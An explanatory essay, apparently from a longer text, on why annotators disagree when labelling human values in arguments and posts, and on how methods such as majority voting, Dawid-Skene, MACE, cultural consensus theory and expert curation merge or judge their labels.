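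The raters first practised on four invented posts and could not continue until they answered correctly. They then took a screening test of four posts that clearly did or did not express self-directed action or concern for one's public image. Anyone with fewer than two correct answers had to leave. The test was lenient, since someone guessing yes or no at random would pass about 69 percent of the time.

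Raters first marked which broad regions of the circle they saw in a post, then considered the narrower values only within those regions. This takes less effort than answering 19 separate questions about every post, but a rater who says no to a broad region never considers the values inside it. One early disagreement can therefore become a disagreement about several values.

To measure how well two people's ratings of the same post agreed, Epstein and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how each person ordered the 19 values. The mean correlation was 0.201, where 1 means the orders match and 0 means they are unrelated.

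The researchers explain that this figure understates agreement, because most ratings are zero and a small change to one rating can shift the ranks of many values. If one rater gives a post a 1 for caring, another gives it a 1 for tolerance, and both give zeros for everything else, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is about −0.05. If both give only zeros, they agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined and is left out of the average. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare raters and models with each other and warn against reading it in absolute terms.

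They also found that a typical rater was 1.1 points from the average of the others on the seven-point scale. The gap was widest for caring and humility, at 1.6 points each, followed by dependability at 1.5. It was only 0.4 for personal security, but raters rarely saw that value in a post, so they had little room to differ. A value's subjectivity is also not fixed. Dependability was among the most disputed values in these posts but had the highest agreement of the eight values that Homayounirad and colleagues examined in arguments.

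### Do people see their own values?

Epstein and colleagues also knew the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, raters who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. These were dominance, resources, achievement, self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. The researchers suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read.

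If Alice and Bob project their own values onto posts, being more careful would not remove that cause of disagreement. But caring, humility and dependability are not among the eight values that showed a correlation, so projection does not account for the values on which raters differed most. The correlation can also arise without projection, if people who tend to give high ratings do so for both their own values and posts. However, that habit should affect all 19 values, not just eight.

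Annotators' backgrounds also had some influence. Republicans were more likely than others to see hedonism, stimulation, humility, care for nature and both kinds of self-direction in a post, while age made a difference only for interpersonal conformity. Such group differences usually explain little about a particular answer. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how texts and annotators' characteristics jointly affect labels, concludes that variation in labels may come more from individual reactions to certain texts than from either factor alone. Knowing Bob's party might help predict his answers on average without explaining why fresh ideas made him think of security. Kiesel and colleagues collected no personal information from their workers, so nobody can test the 2022 labels for projection.

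### What a personalised model can show

If disagreement were only noise, a rater's past answers would not help predict how that rater will differ from the majority in the future. Epstein and colleagues tested this by building a model that adjusts its predictions to each rater.

The researchers first looked for questions that divide people. In a preliminary study, 51 participants rated the same 30 posts for all 19 values, or 570 combinations of post and value. The researchers subtracted the average rating for each combination from the individual ratings, leaving only people's differences from the average. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in these differences. The top 25 patterns covered 86 percent of the variation. For each pattern, they picked the combination that expressed it most strongly, which gave them 25 calibration questions. The post "getting the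 nice plates out for the holidays", for example, appears twice, once with a question about novelty and once with one about pleasure.

All 1,079 raters answered the 25 questions. The researchers trained GPT-4o to predict the average rating, using 600 posts on which people had largely agreed. For each value, a statistical model then combined this prediction with a rater's 25 answers to estimate that rater's rating. The test used 1,496 posts excluded from training.

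| Compared with one person's ratings | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on the average | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The personalised model matched people's ratings better than the average of the other raters did, at 0.334 against 0.260. However, most posts had only a handful of raters, so that average was unreliable. GPT-4o trained on the average reached 0.294 without any information about the individual. The calibration answers account for the personalised model's further gain of 0.04, which is a better measure of what personalisation added than the 0.074 gap between the model and the other raters' average.

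Even a gain of 0.04 is hard to explain if disagreement is pure noise, because random slips cannot be predicted from 25 earlier answers. Something about each rater must be stable, which might be a distinctive understanding of values or a habit in using the scale. Giving higher numbers to everything does not affect the rank correlation as long as the order of the values stays the same, but leaving weakly expressed values at zero or using the word "caring" generously does. A model can learn such habits without learning anything about how a person understands a post. The test used new posts but the same people, so it does not show how well the method would work for a stranger who answers the 25 questions.

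*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework for distinguishing these possibilities. In it, a label depends on how difficult the item is, the annotator's stable habits (such as always giving low numbers), momentary lapses, and how the annotator interprets that particular item. Seeing equality in the multi-party argument is an interpretation if the annotator still sees it on a second look.

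When Chew and colleagues reanalysed Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, the apparent source of error depended on what they counted as an error. Departures from the consensus varied mostly from item to item, while labels that annotators later rejected themselves varied mostly from person to person. Some annotators also approved particular annotators' explanations more often than their general strictness would predict, which Chew and colleagues take as a sign of shared interpretations. But there were only four annotators, and the 16 pairings included each person's judgements of their own explanations, so a preference for their own reasoning could have contributed.

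Chew and colleagues warn that such patterns do not prove that several answers are correct. Two people may agree consistently because they rely on the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. Experts may agree with one another and disagree with novices because the experts are right. The same caution applies to the personalised model, which can predict a consistent misunderstanding as well as it can predict a consistent point of view.

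### The load of 54 questions

Kiesel and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in their own data "arose from the complexity of annotating 54 values at once", and that workers sometimes confused values despite having descriptions of them. They expected training annotators on the most disputed arguments to reduce the problem. If they are right, much of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the task and is little evidence of how subjective values are.

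The workers' pace makes this believable, but Kiesel and colleagues do not report an experiment that varied the number of values. Annotators in other studies had less demanding tasks and still disagreed often. Chetvergov and colleagues gave annotators only ten values and a guide with definitions and examples that they could consult throughout. These annotators still often disagreed, though having to choose a single value probably contributed. Epstein and colleagues used 19 values, training and a branching questionnaire, and they argue that the remaining low agreement shows that not every case has a single truth. But their raters had less than two minutes per post, and the gating test did little to ensure that they understood the values.

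Overload and differences in outlook can also combine to cause disagreement. A worker who has three seconds for a question is likely to accept or reject the first justification that comes to mind, which may depend on what they care about. A direct test would randomly assign workers to answer either all 54 questions or only a few about the same arguments. Suppose Alice judged the multi-party argument for achievement alone, with time to think. If she now said yes, she had probably overlooked achievement among the other 53 questions. If she still said no and could explain why, a shorter list would not have resolved her disagreement with Bob.

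## How are several judgements merged into one label?

Whatever caused Alice and Bob's disagreement about the multi-party argument, each column of the label file can hold only one answer for that argument, a 1 or a 0. The simplest way to choose it is a majority vote, which marks a value as present if at least two of the three workers said yes.

### Majority vote

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied jury decisions. If three people are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When each person is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Larger groups do better as long as each person is right more than half the time. For example, a majority of eleven people who are each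 right 60 percent of the time is right about 75 percent of the time. If each person is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than one person alone, so three people who are each right 40 percent of the time reach only 35 percent.

When a value is rare, annotators can be right well over half the time and still miss most of the arguments that appeal to it. Suppose 8 percent of arguments appeal to a value, and each annotator recognises 40 percent of these appeals and wrongly says yes to 2 percent of the other arguments. Each annotator is then right 93.4 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three raises this to 94.7 percent. But the majority finds only 35 percent of the appeals, fewer than a single annotator does. The improvement comes entirely from removing mistaken yeses.

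A majority vote also gives everyone equal weight, so two careless workers who choose the same label can outvote a careful one. This is a problem on crowdsourcing sites, where some workers click the first option every time because they are paid by the task.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

Doctors who take the same patient's history sometimes record different answers, with no correct record to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without one. Applied to value labels, their method estimates how often each worker says yes when the value is present and how often they say yes when it is absent. Both rates are high for a permissive worker and low for a strict one. The method also estimates the value's prevalence, the share of arguments that appeal to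 it.

The difficulty is circular. With the correct labels, one could count each worker's errors, and with the error rates, one could work out the most probable labels. Dawid and Skene break the circle by alternating between the two:

1. Start with provisional labels, such as the share of workers who said yes to each argument.
2. Use these labels to estimate the prevalence and everyone's error rates. An argument with a 70 percent chance of being a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no.
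3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probability of a yes for each argument, then return to step 2 until the numbers settle.

This procedure is called expectation maximisation (EM). Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prevalence of each possible answer by the probability that each worker would have voted as they did if that answer were correct.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two categories, here called A and B. Category A covers 20 percent of items. Two annotators vote for A and one for B.

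| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes A when A is correct | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Votes A when B is correct | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Vote on this item | A | A | B |

For A, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. For B, it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. The probability of A is therefore 11 percent, although A won the vote. If the two categories were equally common, the probability of A would still be only 34 percent, because the third annotator is much more accurate than the other two.

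An annotator who votes A 90 percent of the time regardless of the item has no effect on the result, because their vote contributes the same factor to both products. Biased annotators are still useful, since a strict annotator's yes and a permissive annotator's no are both very informative. Even an annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, though Passonneau and Carpenter note that the method fails if too many annotators are like this.

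### How MACE works

Both of the argument datasets that Kiesel, Mirzakhmedova and their colleagues built rely on a related method, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues presented it in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013) as a way to identify "spammers", their term for annotators who maximise their pay by giving quick answers unrelated to the task.

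In their model, each item has one true label. With probability θ (theta), a worker reports it. Otherwise the worker answers from a personal habit, such as always clicking the first option or choosing at random. If *h* is the share of yeses among a worker's habitual answers, then:

P(yes vote, if the value is present) = θ + (1 − θ)*h*

P(yes vote, if the value is absent) = (1 − θ)*h*

In the model, workers always answer correctly when they try and can be right by luck when they answer from habit. Hovy and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for MTurk, but they accept it to keep the model simple, since a model with too many adjustable numbers can fit coincidences in the data rather than real patterns.

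For yes-or-no questions, the assumption affects the meaning of θ more than the arithmetic. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that θ is the difference between a worker's two yes rates. A permissive worker who recognises 95 percent of the appeals to a value and also says yes to 30 percent of the other arguments gets a θ of 0.65 and an *h* of 0.86. A worker who ignored the text 35 percent of the time and pressed yes in 86 percent of those cases would get the same numbers. The same votes can therefore come from a low threshold for "might this be their justification?" or from a lack of attention, but the model describes both as spamming.

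Hovy and colleagues fit the model by running 50 rounds of EM from random starting values. Because EM can settle on a mediocre solution, they repeat this from 100 starting points and keep the solution that makes the observed votes most probable. Another version adds a prior belief that people either try or do not care, with few in between. It estimated workers' reliability better, and on three language tasks with expert answers, its θs had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with workers' actual accuracy.

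MACE also identified slightly more correct labels than majority voting. Its accuracy was 93 percent against 90 on a task about whether one text implies another, and 94 against 93 on a task about the order of events. On a task about the meanings of words, where nearly all the workers were right, both methods reached 99 percent. These tests show that MACE works when experts can supply an answer key, but not how it performs when careful readers defend opposite answers, as they do about the humility of a post about disabilities.

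MACE measures how uncertain each label is by the entropy over the possible answers, which is zero when one answer is certain. Users can leave the least certain items unlabelled. When Hovy and colleagues did this for the least certain quarter, accuracy on the rest rose to 98 percent in the first two tasks. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used the score to help choose arguments for their expert to review. The expert also reviewed disputed arguments from the sermons and newspaper editorials.

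### One trusted worker against two

Suppose three workers judge whether an argument appeals to a certain value. One has a θ of 0.9 and says yes. The other two each have a θ of 0.4 and say no. When answering from habit, each worker says yes 10 percent of the time.

| Vote | Probability if the value is present | Probability if the value is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, θ = 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
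| No, θ = 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 |
| No, θ = 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| All three votes | 0.265 | 0.0088 |

These votes are about 30 times as probable if the value is present as if it is absent. If presence and absence were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the value is present is 30/31, or about 0.97, so the trusted worker's yes outweighs the other two workers' no votes.

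If only 5 percent of arguments appeal to this value, the odds before the vote are 1 to 19 instead of even, and the probability of yes falls to 0.61. The merged label is still yes, but the entropy rises from 0.21 to 0.96 bits, where 1 bit is the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

The prior can also change the label itself. Suppose three workers each have a θ of 0.6 and the same habit of mostly answering no, and one says yes while the other two say no. The probability that the value is present is 0.69 with a 50 percent prior and 0.11 with a 5 percent prior, so the label is yes in the first case and no in the second. One yes can outweigh two noes from equally trusted workers because a yes is stronger evidence when workers rarely say it out of habit.

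Hovy and colleagues' published model uses even odds, which suits tasks with balanced answers better than a list of 54 values that are mostly absent. The current version of the program lets users enter how common each label is. With even odds, merging could make rare values look more frequent than a majority vote would, but the effect depends on the θs and habits that the program estimates from the votes.

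Kiesel and colleagues ran MACE separately for each value, as its developer recommends for multi-label tasks. Each worker therefore has 54 θs, one per value, and can count as reliable on health but unreliable on humility. This is sensible if people understand some values better than others. But there is little evidence of how reliable each worker is on a rare value. Only about ten of the American arguments appeal to "be neat and tidy", so many workers may never have judged one.

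### How a consistent reading becomes poor work

Suppose that Alice, Bob and a third worker, Carol, judge whether each of 100 arguments appeals to equality. Twenty mention equality outright, and all three workers say yes. Another 20 do not mention it but would extend an opportunity to everyone. Alice says yes to these and could explain why, while Bob and Carol say no. All three say no to the remaining 60.

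| Arguments | Alice | Bob | Carol | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that mention equality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 that extend an opportunity | Yes | No | No | No |
| 60 others | No | No | No | No |

Without extra priors, the best fit gives Bob and Carol a θ of 1 and Alice a θ of 0.75, as if Alice reported the truth three quarters of the time and otherwise said yes regardless of the argument. This account reproduces her totals exactly, but it is false because she said yes to precisely the arguments that shared a feature she cared about. Extra priors would change the numbers, but Alice would still look less reliable than her colleagues.

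Her 20 additional yeses are missing from the dataset. Because Bob and Carol appear infallible, the merged labels for these arguments have an entropy of zero, so a researcher who checks only low-confidence labels would never look at them.

If someone who reads the arguments as Alice does replaced Carol, 40 arguments would receive the label instead of 20, and Bob would seem to say no out of habit half of the time. Whether equality appears in 20 or 40 percent of the same arguments would depend on whom the researchers happened to hire.

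MACE has to treat dissent this way because the workers' votes are its only information about the truth. This is reasonable when many of the workers are spammers, since people who ignore the text seldom agree with each other except by accident. It is less reasonable for a group that researchers have already screened, such as Kiesel and colleagues' workers. More of their remaining dissent may have come from people who were trying, though at three seconds a question, some of it surely came from haste.

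Multiplying the workers' probabilities also assumes that their mistakes are independent. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marked names in text and tended to overlook the same difficult ones. Three people who miss a name for the same reason provide little more evidence than one, but the calculation treats them as three independent judgements. If people labelling values shared a misunderstanding, the calculation would likewise assign high confidence to a wrong label.

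### A set of values nobody chose

Merging one value at a time can also produce a combination that no worker had in mind. Suppose three workers each find two values in an argument:

| | Security | Equality | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worker 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If three workers each choose two of the same three values, and each leaves out a different one, every value gets two votes out of three. A majority vote then gives the argument all three values, although every worker thought that one of them did not belong. If each worker instead chooses a single value and all three choose differently, a majority vote leaves the argument with no values, even though every worker found one. MACE can also produce sets of values that no worker chose, because it calculates each value separately and ignores which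 values a worker chose together.

Merging labels this way is harmless if each label answers an independent question. A researcher who counts how many arguments mention security needs only the first column. It is more of a problem for a researcher studying how an argument works as a whole. Worker 1 may have understood the argument as a demand for equal protection and worker 2 as a defence of an established order, and combining the two readings does not produce a coherent third one.

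Kiesel and colleagues had to correct a related problem by hand. Workers were supposed to avoid choosing more than ten values for an argument, but MACE assigned more than ten to 48 arguments. For these, the researchers kept only the five to seven most prevalent values. Some workers may have ignored the advice, but the merged set can exceed ten values even if every worker follows it, because each value is merged separately.

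### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists face the same problem when villagers give conflicting answers about diseases or plants, as they often do, and the ethnographer doesn't know which answers are right or who knows the most. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a way to estimate both, which became known as cultural consensus theory. Unlike MACE, it also includes a test of whether the people share one set of answers.

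They make three assumptions:

- All informants share one answer key, which Romney and colleagues call a "common truth".
- Informants answer independently, so that any resemblance between them comes from knowing the same key.
- Each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

That chance is the informant's competence, *D*. Informants who do not know an answer guess among the options with equal probability. For yes-or-no questions, two informants *i* and *j* then give matching answers with probability

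*M*<sub>ij</sub> = *D*<sub>i</sub>*D*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − *D*<sub>i</sub>*D*<sub>j</sub>)/2

Rearranging gives *D*<sub>i</sub>*D*<sub>j</sub> = 2*M*<sub>ij</sub> − 1, so the rate at which two people's answers match gives the product of their competences. A third person's answers make it possible to calculate each competence separately. Suppose the first two people match on 82 percent of questions, and each matches the third on 66 percent. The products are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32, which fit only if the competences are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. This calculation doesn't use the answer key. Bayes' rule then gives the most probable key, with more weight on the answers of more competent people.

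With three people, there are as many equations as unknowns. With four, there are six equations for four unknowns, and with 20 there are 190 for 20. The extra equations let researchers test whether a single competence for each person reproduces the whole table of matches. They do this with factor analysis, which looks for the main patterns in the table. The first pattern should be several times as strong as the second, with a positive value for everyone, and the remaining patterns should be small and tail off slowly. If the test fails, the people may not share the relevant knowledge, or the questions may not belong to a shared body of knowledge.

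Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first pattern was about five times as strong as the second (13.95 against 2.71). The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. With only four students, two of whom did poorly, it still recovered 37. With all 41, it missed only the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most students wrongly thought this was true, and no method that relies only on their answers could have identified it as false.

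Value researchers could run such a test on workers' individual votes, but the standard version would need changes. It assumes that people who do not know the answer choose yes and no equally often. Two workers who answer no to everything agree on every question, so both would receive a perfect competence score of 1. When a value is rare, workers who answer no out of habit would therefore appear to be experts. The standard version also assumes that all questions are equally difficult, but an appeal to health is usually easier to spot than an appeal to humility.

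A group can also pass the test despite a stable disagreement. Alice, Bob and Carol pass automatically because there are only three of them, and Alice gets a competence of 0.6 while the others get perfect scores. Suppose instead that ten people read like Alice and ten like Bob. Members of each group always agree with one another, and the two groups agree on 80 of the 100 arguments. The first pattern would still be about four times as strong as the second and positive for everyone. Only the complete absence of a third pattern would suggest that the group had split in two. The test is good at detecting people who share no understanding of equality, but less good at detecting people who agree on the obvious cases and differ consistently on the others, as one would expect of value annotators.

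### Removing deviant labels

Some researchers clean the individual judgements before merging them. In their 2022 study of moral language, Mokhberian and colleagues tried discarding single labels as well as whole texts. They first used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each judgement they then measured *a*, the average distance from the text to others with the same label, and *b*, the average distance to texts with the nearest different label. The silhouette coefficient combines the two:

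silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If a tweet labelled "authority" is on average 0.8 away from other authority tweets and 0.6 away from tweets labelled "degradation", its silhouette is −0.25. Mokhberian and colleagues treat labels with low silhouettes as likely errors and remove them, but keep other annotators' labels for the same text.

Removing them improved the classifier's scores on all three datasets, while removing the same share of data at random did not. This is better evidence than they had for discarding disputed texts. But they again cleaned the test data too, which favours a classifier that relies on similarities between texts.

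A label that differs from those on similar texts is also not necessarily wrong. If most annotators read tweets about arrests as appeals to authority, someone who consistently sees cheating in them will receive low scores and have many labels removed, as happened to Alice's yeses. Mokhberian and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest removing labels from each demographic group in proportion, or giving priority to keeping labels from minorities. This would protect groups that researchers have recorded, but not people who differ from others of the same age, sex and party.

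### Merged labels in a language model's prompt

Merged labels might be harder to learn than one person's judgements if they combine readings that do not fit together. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models that learned from examples in their prompts. The study used labels from five annotators in the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and six in GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotions. Each prompt contained 45 labelled examples and a new text to label. The example texts and their order stayed the same, while the labels came either from one annotator or from the merged set. The study then compared the model's answers with labels from the same source as those in the prompt.

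Across six models and both datasets, the merged labels were among the hardest to predict, averaging the 22nd percentile for predictability when ranked alongside individual annotators. Annotators whose labels closely matched the merged ones also tended to be harder to predict than more idiosyncratic annotators. Chochlakis and colleagues suggest that merging makes labels inconsistent because different annotators' judgements prevail on different texts. If one example in the prompt reflects Alice's understanding of equality and the next reflects Bob's, the model may find no rule that fits both and fall back on its prior understanding.

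This evidence is limited because each test used at most 100 texts, many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant, and the models included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old. The merged labels also usually matched those of at least one annotator, so they rarely mixed different opinions. Even with the best individual annotators, the models did much worse than smaller programs trained specifically for the task, so merging explains only part of the models' difficulty.

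An annotator's labels can be predictable without being right, so the experiment does not establish that individual labels are better readings of the text. One annotator in the Reddit corpus chose "authority" more often than the others, even when a comment only mentioned an authority figure. The models learned this pattern from the prompt because it was consistent, and a crude rule can be easier to learn than a subtle judgement.

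In the follow-up *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues looked for a way to reject errors without rejecting minority views. They called a label reasonable if someone who would choose differently could still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. To test a label, they put the text and its label among the examples in a prompt, then asked a language model to label the same text. The model could simply copy the label, so they took a different answer as a sign that the label was implausible. The models repeated different annotators' labels at similarly high rates, even when those annotators often disagreed, but repeated merged labels less often.

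This supports the earlier finding, although a language model's judgements of plausibility are themselves open to question. The researchers stress that the method can be wrong. When they used the model to correct the labels in both the training and test data, a separate classifier's F1 score, which balances missed labels against wrongly assigned ones, rose by only 0.001 on one dataset and 0.003 on the other. When they corrected only the training data, the score fell on both. The corrections therefore made each dataset slightly more internally consistent but did not help a classifier predict the original labels.

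*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) offers a compromise between merging everyone's labels and modelling each annotator separately. It groups annotators who tend to agree, trains one model for each group, and then takes a majority vote among the models. On subjective tasks, this worked better than training on majority labels or training a separate model for every annotator. Separate models work poorly for annotators who supply few labels. In one dataset, one annotator supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, too few to train a good model. Grouping pools the labels of people with similar readings, so a model can learn Alice's understanding of equality if enough others share it, although that model can still be outvoted.

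### Why researchers still merge

Merging can still be justified, because some workers ignore the text and careful ones make mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators, for example, later withdrew some of their own labels. Keeping every vote as a legitimate perspective would preserve these mistakes. Hovy and colleagues also reasonably object to dropping the annotators who agree least with the others. This always raises agreement, whether or not the dropped annotators were right, and there is no clear point to stop before only one is left. MACE at least keeps everyone's votes and changes only their weight.

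Many uses also require a single answer. A search engine for arguments must either show or omit the austerity argument when someone searches for appeals to stability. A competition needs a common standard for ranking programs. For a social scientist comparing how often a value appears across thousands of texts, removing random labelling mistakes may be worth losing some unusual readings, as long as those readings are not concentrated in the texts being compared.

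Even so, a merged label is easy to misread when it is published alone. In the worked example with even odds, the value has a probability of 0.97, although two of the three workers rejected it. This is the probability that yes is the single correct answer, given certain assumptions about the workers. A soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer, would put yes at 0.33. Mokhberian and colleagues and Chochlakis and colleagues both urge researchers to release the individual judgements. Anyone who doubts that a value has a single correct label can then merge the votes differently or leave them unmerged.

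## Do experts and stricter instructions give truer labels?

A merging procedure can only use the votes that annotators supply, so some researchers have tried to improve the votes. They have recruited people who study values professionally or written instructions that leave less to personal judgement, and the largest of these projects did both.

### Sixty-six experts in nine languages

*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann et al., 2026) describes a dataset that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated from May 2023 to April 2024. The 66 annotators, the 21 curators who reviewed the annotations, and the nine language leads all had research experience with values. The labels cover 74,231 sentences from 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos, in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish.

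Annotators highlighted a stretch of text, chose among Schwartz's 19 refined values, and marked whether the text presented the value as attained or constrained. They prepared with a written guide and a set of flashcards, each showing a sentence and some candidate values. The 238 English cards had four levels of difficulty. The organisers had debated the cards and dropped any they could not agree on, so trainees practised only on sentences with an agreed answer. Everyone then annotated the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen and discussed the differences.

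When a sentence could express several values, annotators were to look for the dominant one, the value expressed most directly and explicitly. They could still assign several if all were clearly present. Every week, the language leads brought difficult cases to the organisers, whose rulings went into the guide.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 when the researchers grouped these into Schwartz's original ten. It varied widely between languages:

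| Language group | Annotators | Alpha, 19 values |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.340 |

The overall figure is almost the same as the 0.49 that Kiesel and colleagues' crowdworkers reached, but the two measure different things. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared only highlights that shared at least half their words, so they did not count cases where one expert saw a value in a sentence and the other highlighted nothing. The experts' alpha therefore measures agreement on which value was present, among people who both saw one in roughly the same words. The crowdworkers' alpha also includes disagreement about whether a value is present.

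All nine groups used the same guide and rulings, so the guide and rulings alone did not determine the labels. Members of the two largest teams agreed least with one another, perhaps because small teams settle on common habits more easily. But the four-member Dutch team did little better, and the groups also read different texts. Each group's alpha stayed roughly stable throughout the project. The weekly rulings may have concerned sentences too unusual to affect the average, or the initial training may already have achieved most of what training could.

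### How the curators settled a disagreement

Two experts disagreed about a sentence from an article on a waiver that lets American states drop part of the test for school bus drivers. According to the sentence, states can concentrate on the requirements critical to safety, and this will put more qualified drivers on the road to get children to school. One expert labelled it universalism (concern for others), and the other labelled it societal security.

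The two experts had also highlighted different words. The first expert's highlight began at the promise of more drivers, while the second's included the opening clause about requirements critical to safety. This extra reference to safety may have influenced the second expert's choice of label.

When two experts highlighted the same words and chose the same labels, the project accepted their annotation automatically. Otherwise, a curator consulted the guide and earlier rulings, then chose a label, changed the highlight or deleted the annotation. Curators took the hardest cases to the project team. They kept more than one value only when they could not clearly decide between them.

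For the bus sentence, the rule about the dominant value favours security, because the sentence refers to safety twice and never mentions fairness or equal treatment. The first expert may still have read the sentence correctly, since someone may want safe school buses out of concern for all children. Under the rule, annotators give such further purposes less weight.

The alphas measure agreement between annotators before curation. Curation produces a single set of labels, and we can't tell from it whether another curator would have made the same decisions. Testing that would require two curators to settle the same disagreements independently. In addition, 12 percent of the texts had only one annotator, so disagreement about them could not be measured.

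Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that curators may have introduced their own bias by favouring consistent readings. They describe the results as "theory-guided, context-sensitive approximations rather than definitive classifications", which seems right. The curated label for the bus sentence, for example, shows which value a curator thought the guide supported.

### What expertise adds

Scharfbillig and colleagues estimate that using experts raises agreement by only about 0.10 or 0.11 in alpha. They cite *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media* (Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya, 2023), in which three experts, 304 crowdworkers and ChatGPT labeled 5,035 posts from the social network VKontakte.

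A gain of 0.10 in alpha is useful but leaves most of the disagreement. If annotators answer yes 8 percent of the time, a second annotator agrees with a first annotator's yes about 53 percent of the time when alpha is 0.49 and about 62 percent when it is 0.59.

The better argument for experts is that they know the theory, including where Schwartz draws the line between benevolence and universalism, which a crowdworker may never have had to consider. Milkova and colleagues therefore treated the experts' labels as the gold standard. This is sensible if a label is meant to apply Schwartz's terms as he defines them. But if the experts' answers are assumed to be correct, any crowdworker who disagrees with them counts as wrong, so the comparison cannot show who understood a post better. Two of the study's three authors took a more cautious position in a later study of VKontakte, treating expert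 annotations as "an interpretative benchmark with its own uncertainty" (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026).

Experts may also be less inclined to see their own values in a text. Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between expert annotators' personal values and their labels. By contrast, Epstein and colleagues found that, for 8 of the 19 values, lay raters who held the value strongly were more likely to see it. However, Scharfbillig and colleagues' 66 annotators, who read different texts in nine languages, were too few to rule out a modest tendency among experts to do the same.

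For the 2023 extension of the argument dataset, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had a single expert, one of the dataset's authors, review the 727 disputed arguments (about 15 percent of the new round) as quality assurance. This has clear advantages, because an author knows what each category is supposed to cover, and one person may treat similar arguments more consistently than a changing group of workers.

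But agreement cannot be measured with only one reviewer, so the data would not reveal that person's slips or habits. Habits are the greater concern because a program can learn them, as one did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. The reviewed arguments included disputed ones from the Islamic sermons and the *New York Times* editorials. These two sources appear only in the test data, to check how well programs handle unfamiliar material, and the reference labels for many of their texts are one person's reading.

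### Collecting readings or enforcing a rule

Researchers often leave open whether a label should record the annotator's own reading or somebody else's rule. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should choose deliberately. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, much as they would in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view, set out in a guide, whether or not they share it. A researcher who wants to know how readers differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants moderators to apply its policy needs prescriptive ones.

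In descriptive annotation, disagreement is part of the finding, so merging the labels into one discards what the researchers set out to record. In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guide or that the guide is unclear, and the researchers should correct the label or clarify the guide. Röttger and colleagues warn that researchers who choose neither approach get data that represent neither a range of views nor one consistent view.

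Epstein and colleagues' ratings of social media posts are descriptive, and the Joint Research Centre's labels are largely prescriptive. Kiesel and colleagues' 2022 dataset falls between the two. Workers were asked whether a value *might* be someone's justification, which invited them to use their own judgement, but the program that merged their labels treated differences in judgement as errors.

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

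| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a detailed guide | 93.7% | 0.78 |

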